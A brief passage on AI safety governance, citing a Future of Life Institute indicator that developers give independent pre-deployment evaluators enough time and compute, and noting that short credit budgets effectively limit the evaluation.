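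Signatories must give independent evaluators enough time and resources, including compute budgets, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). A developer that provides only enough credit for short runs in practice sets the evaluator's limit.
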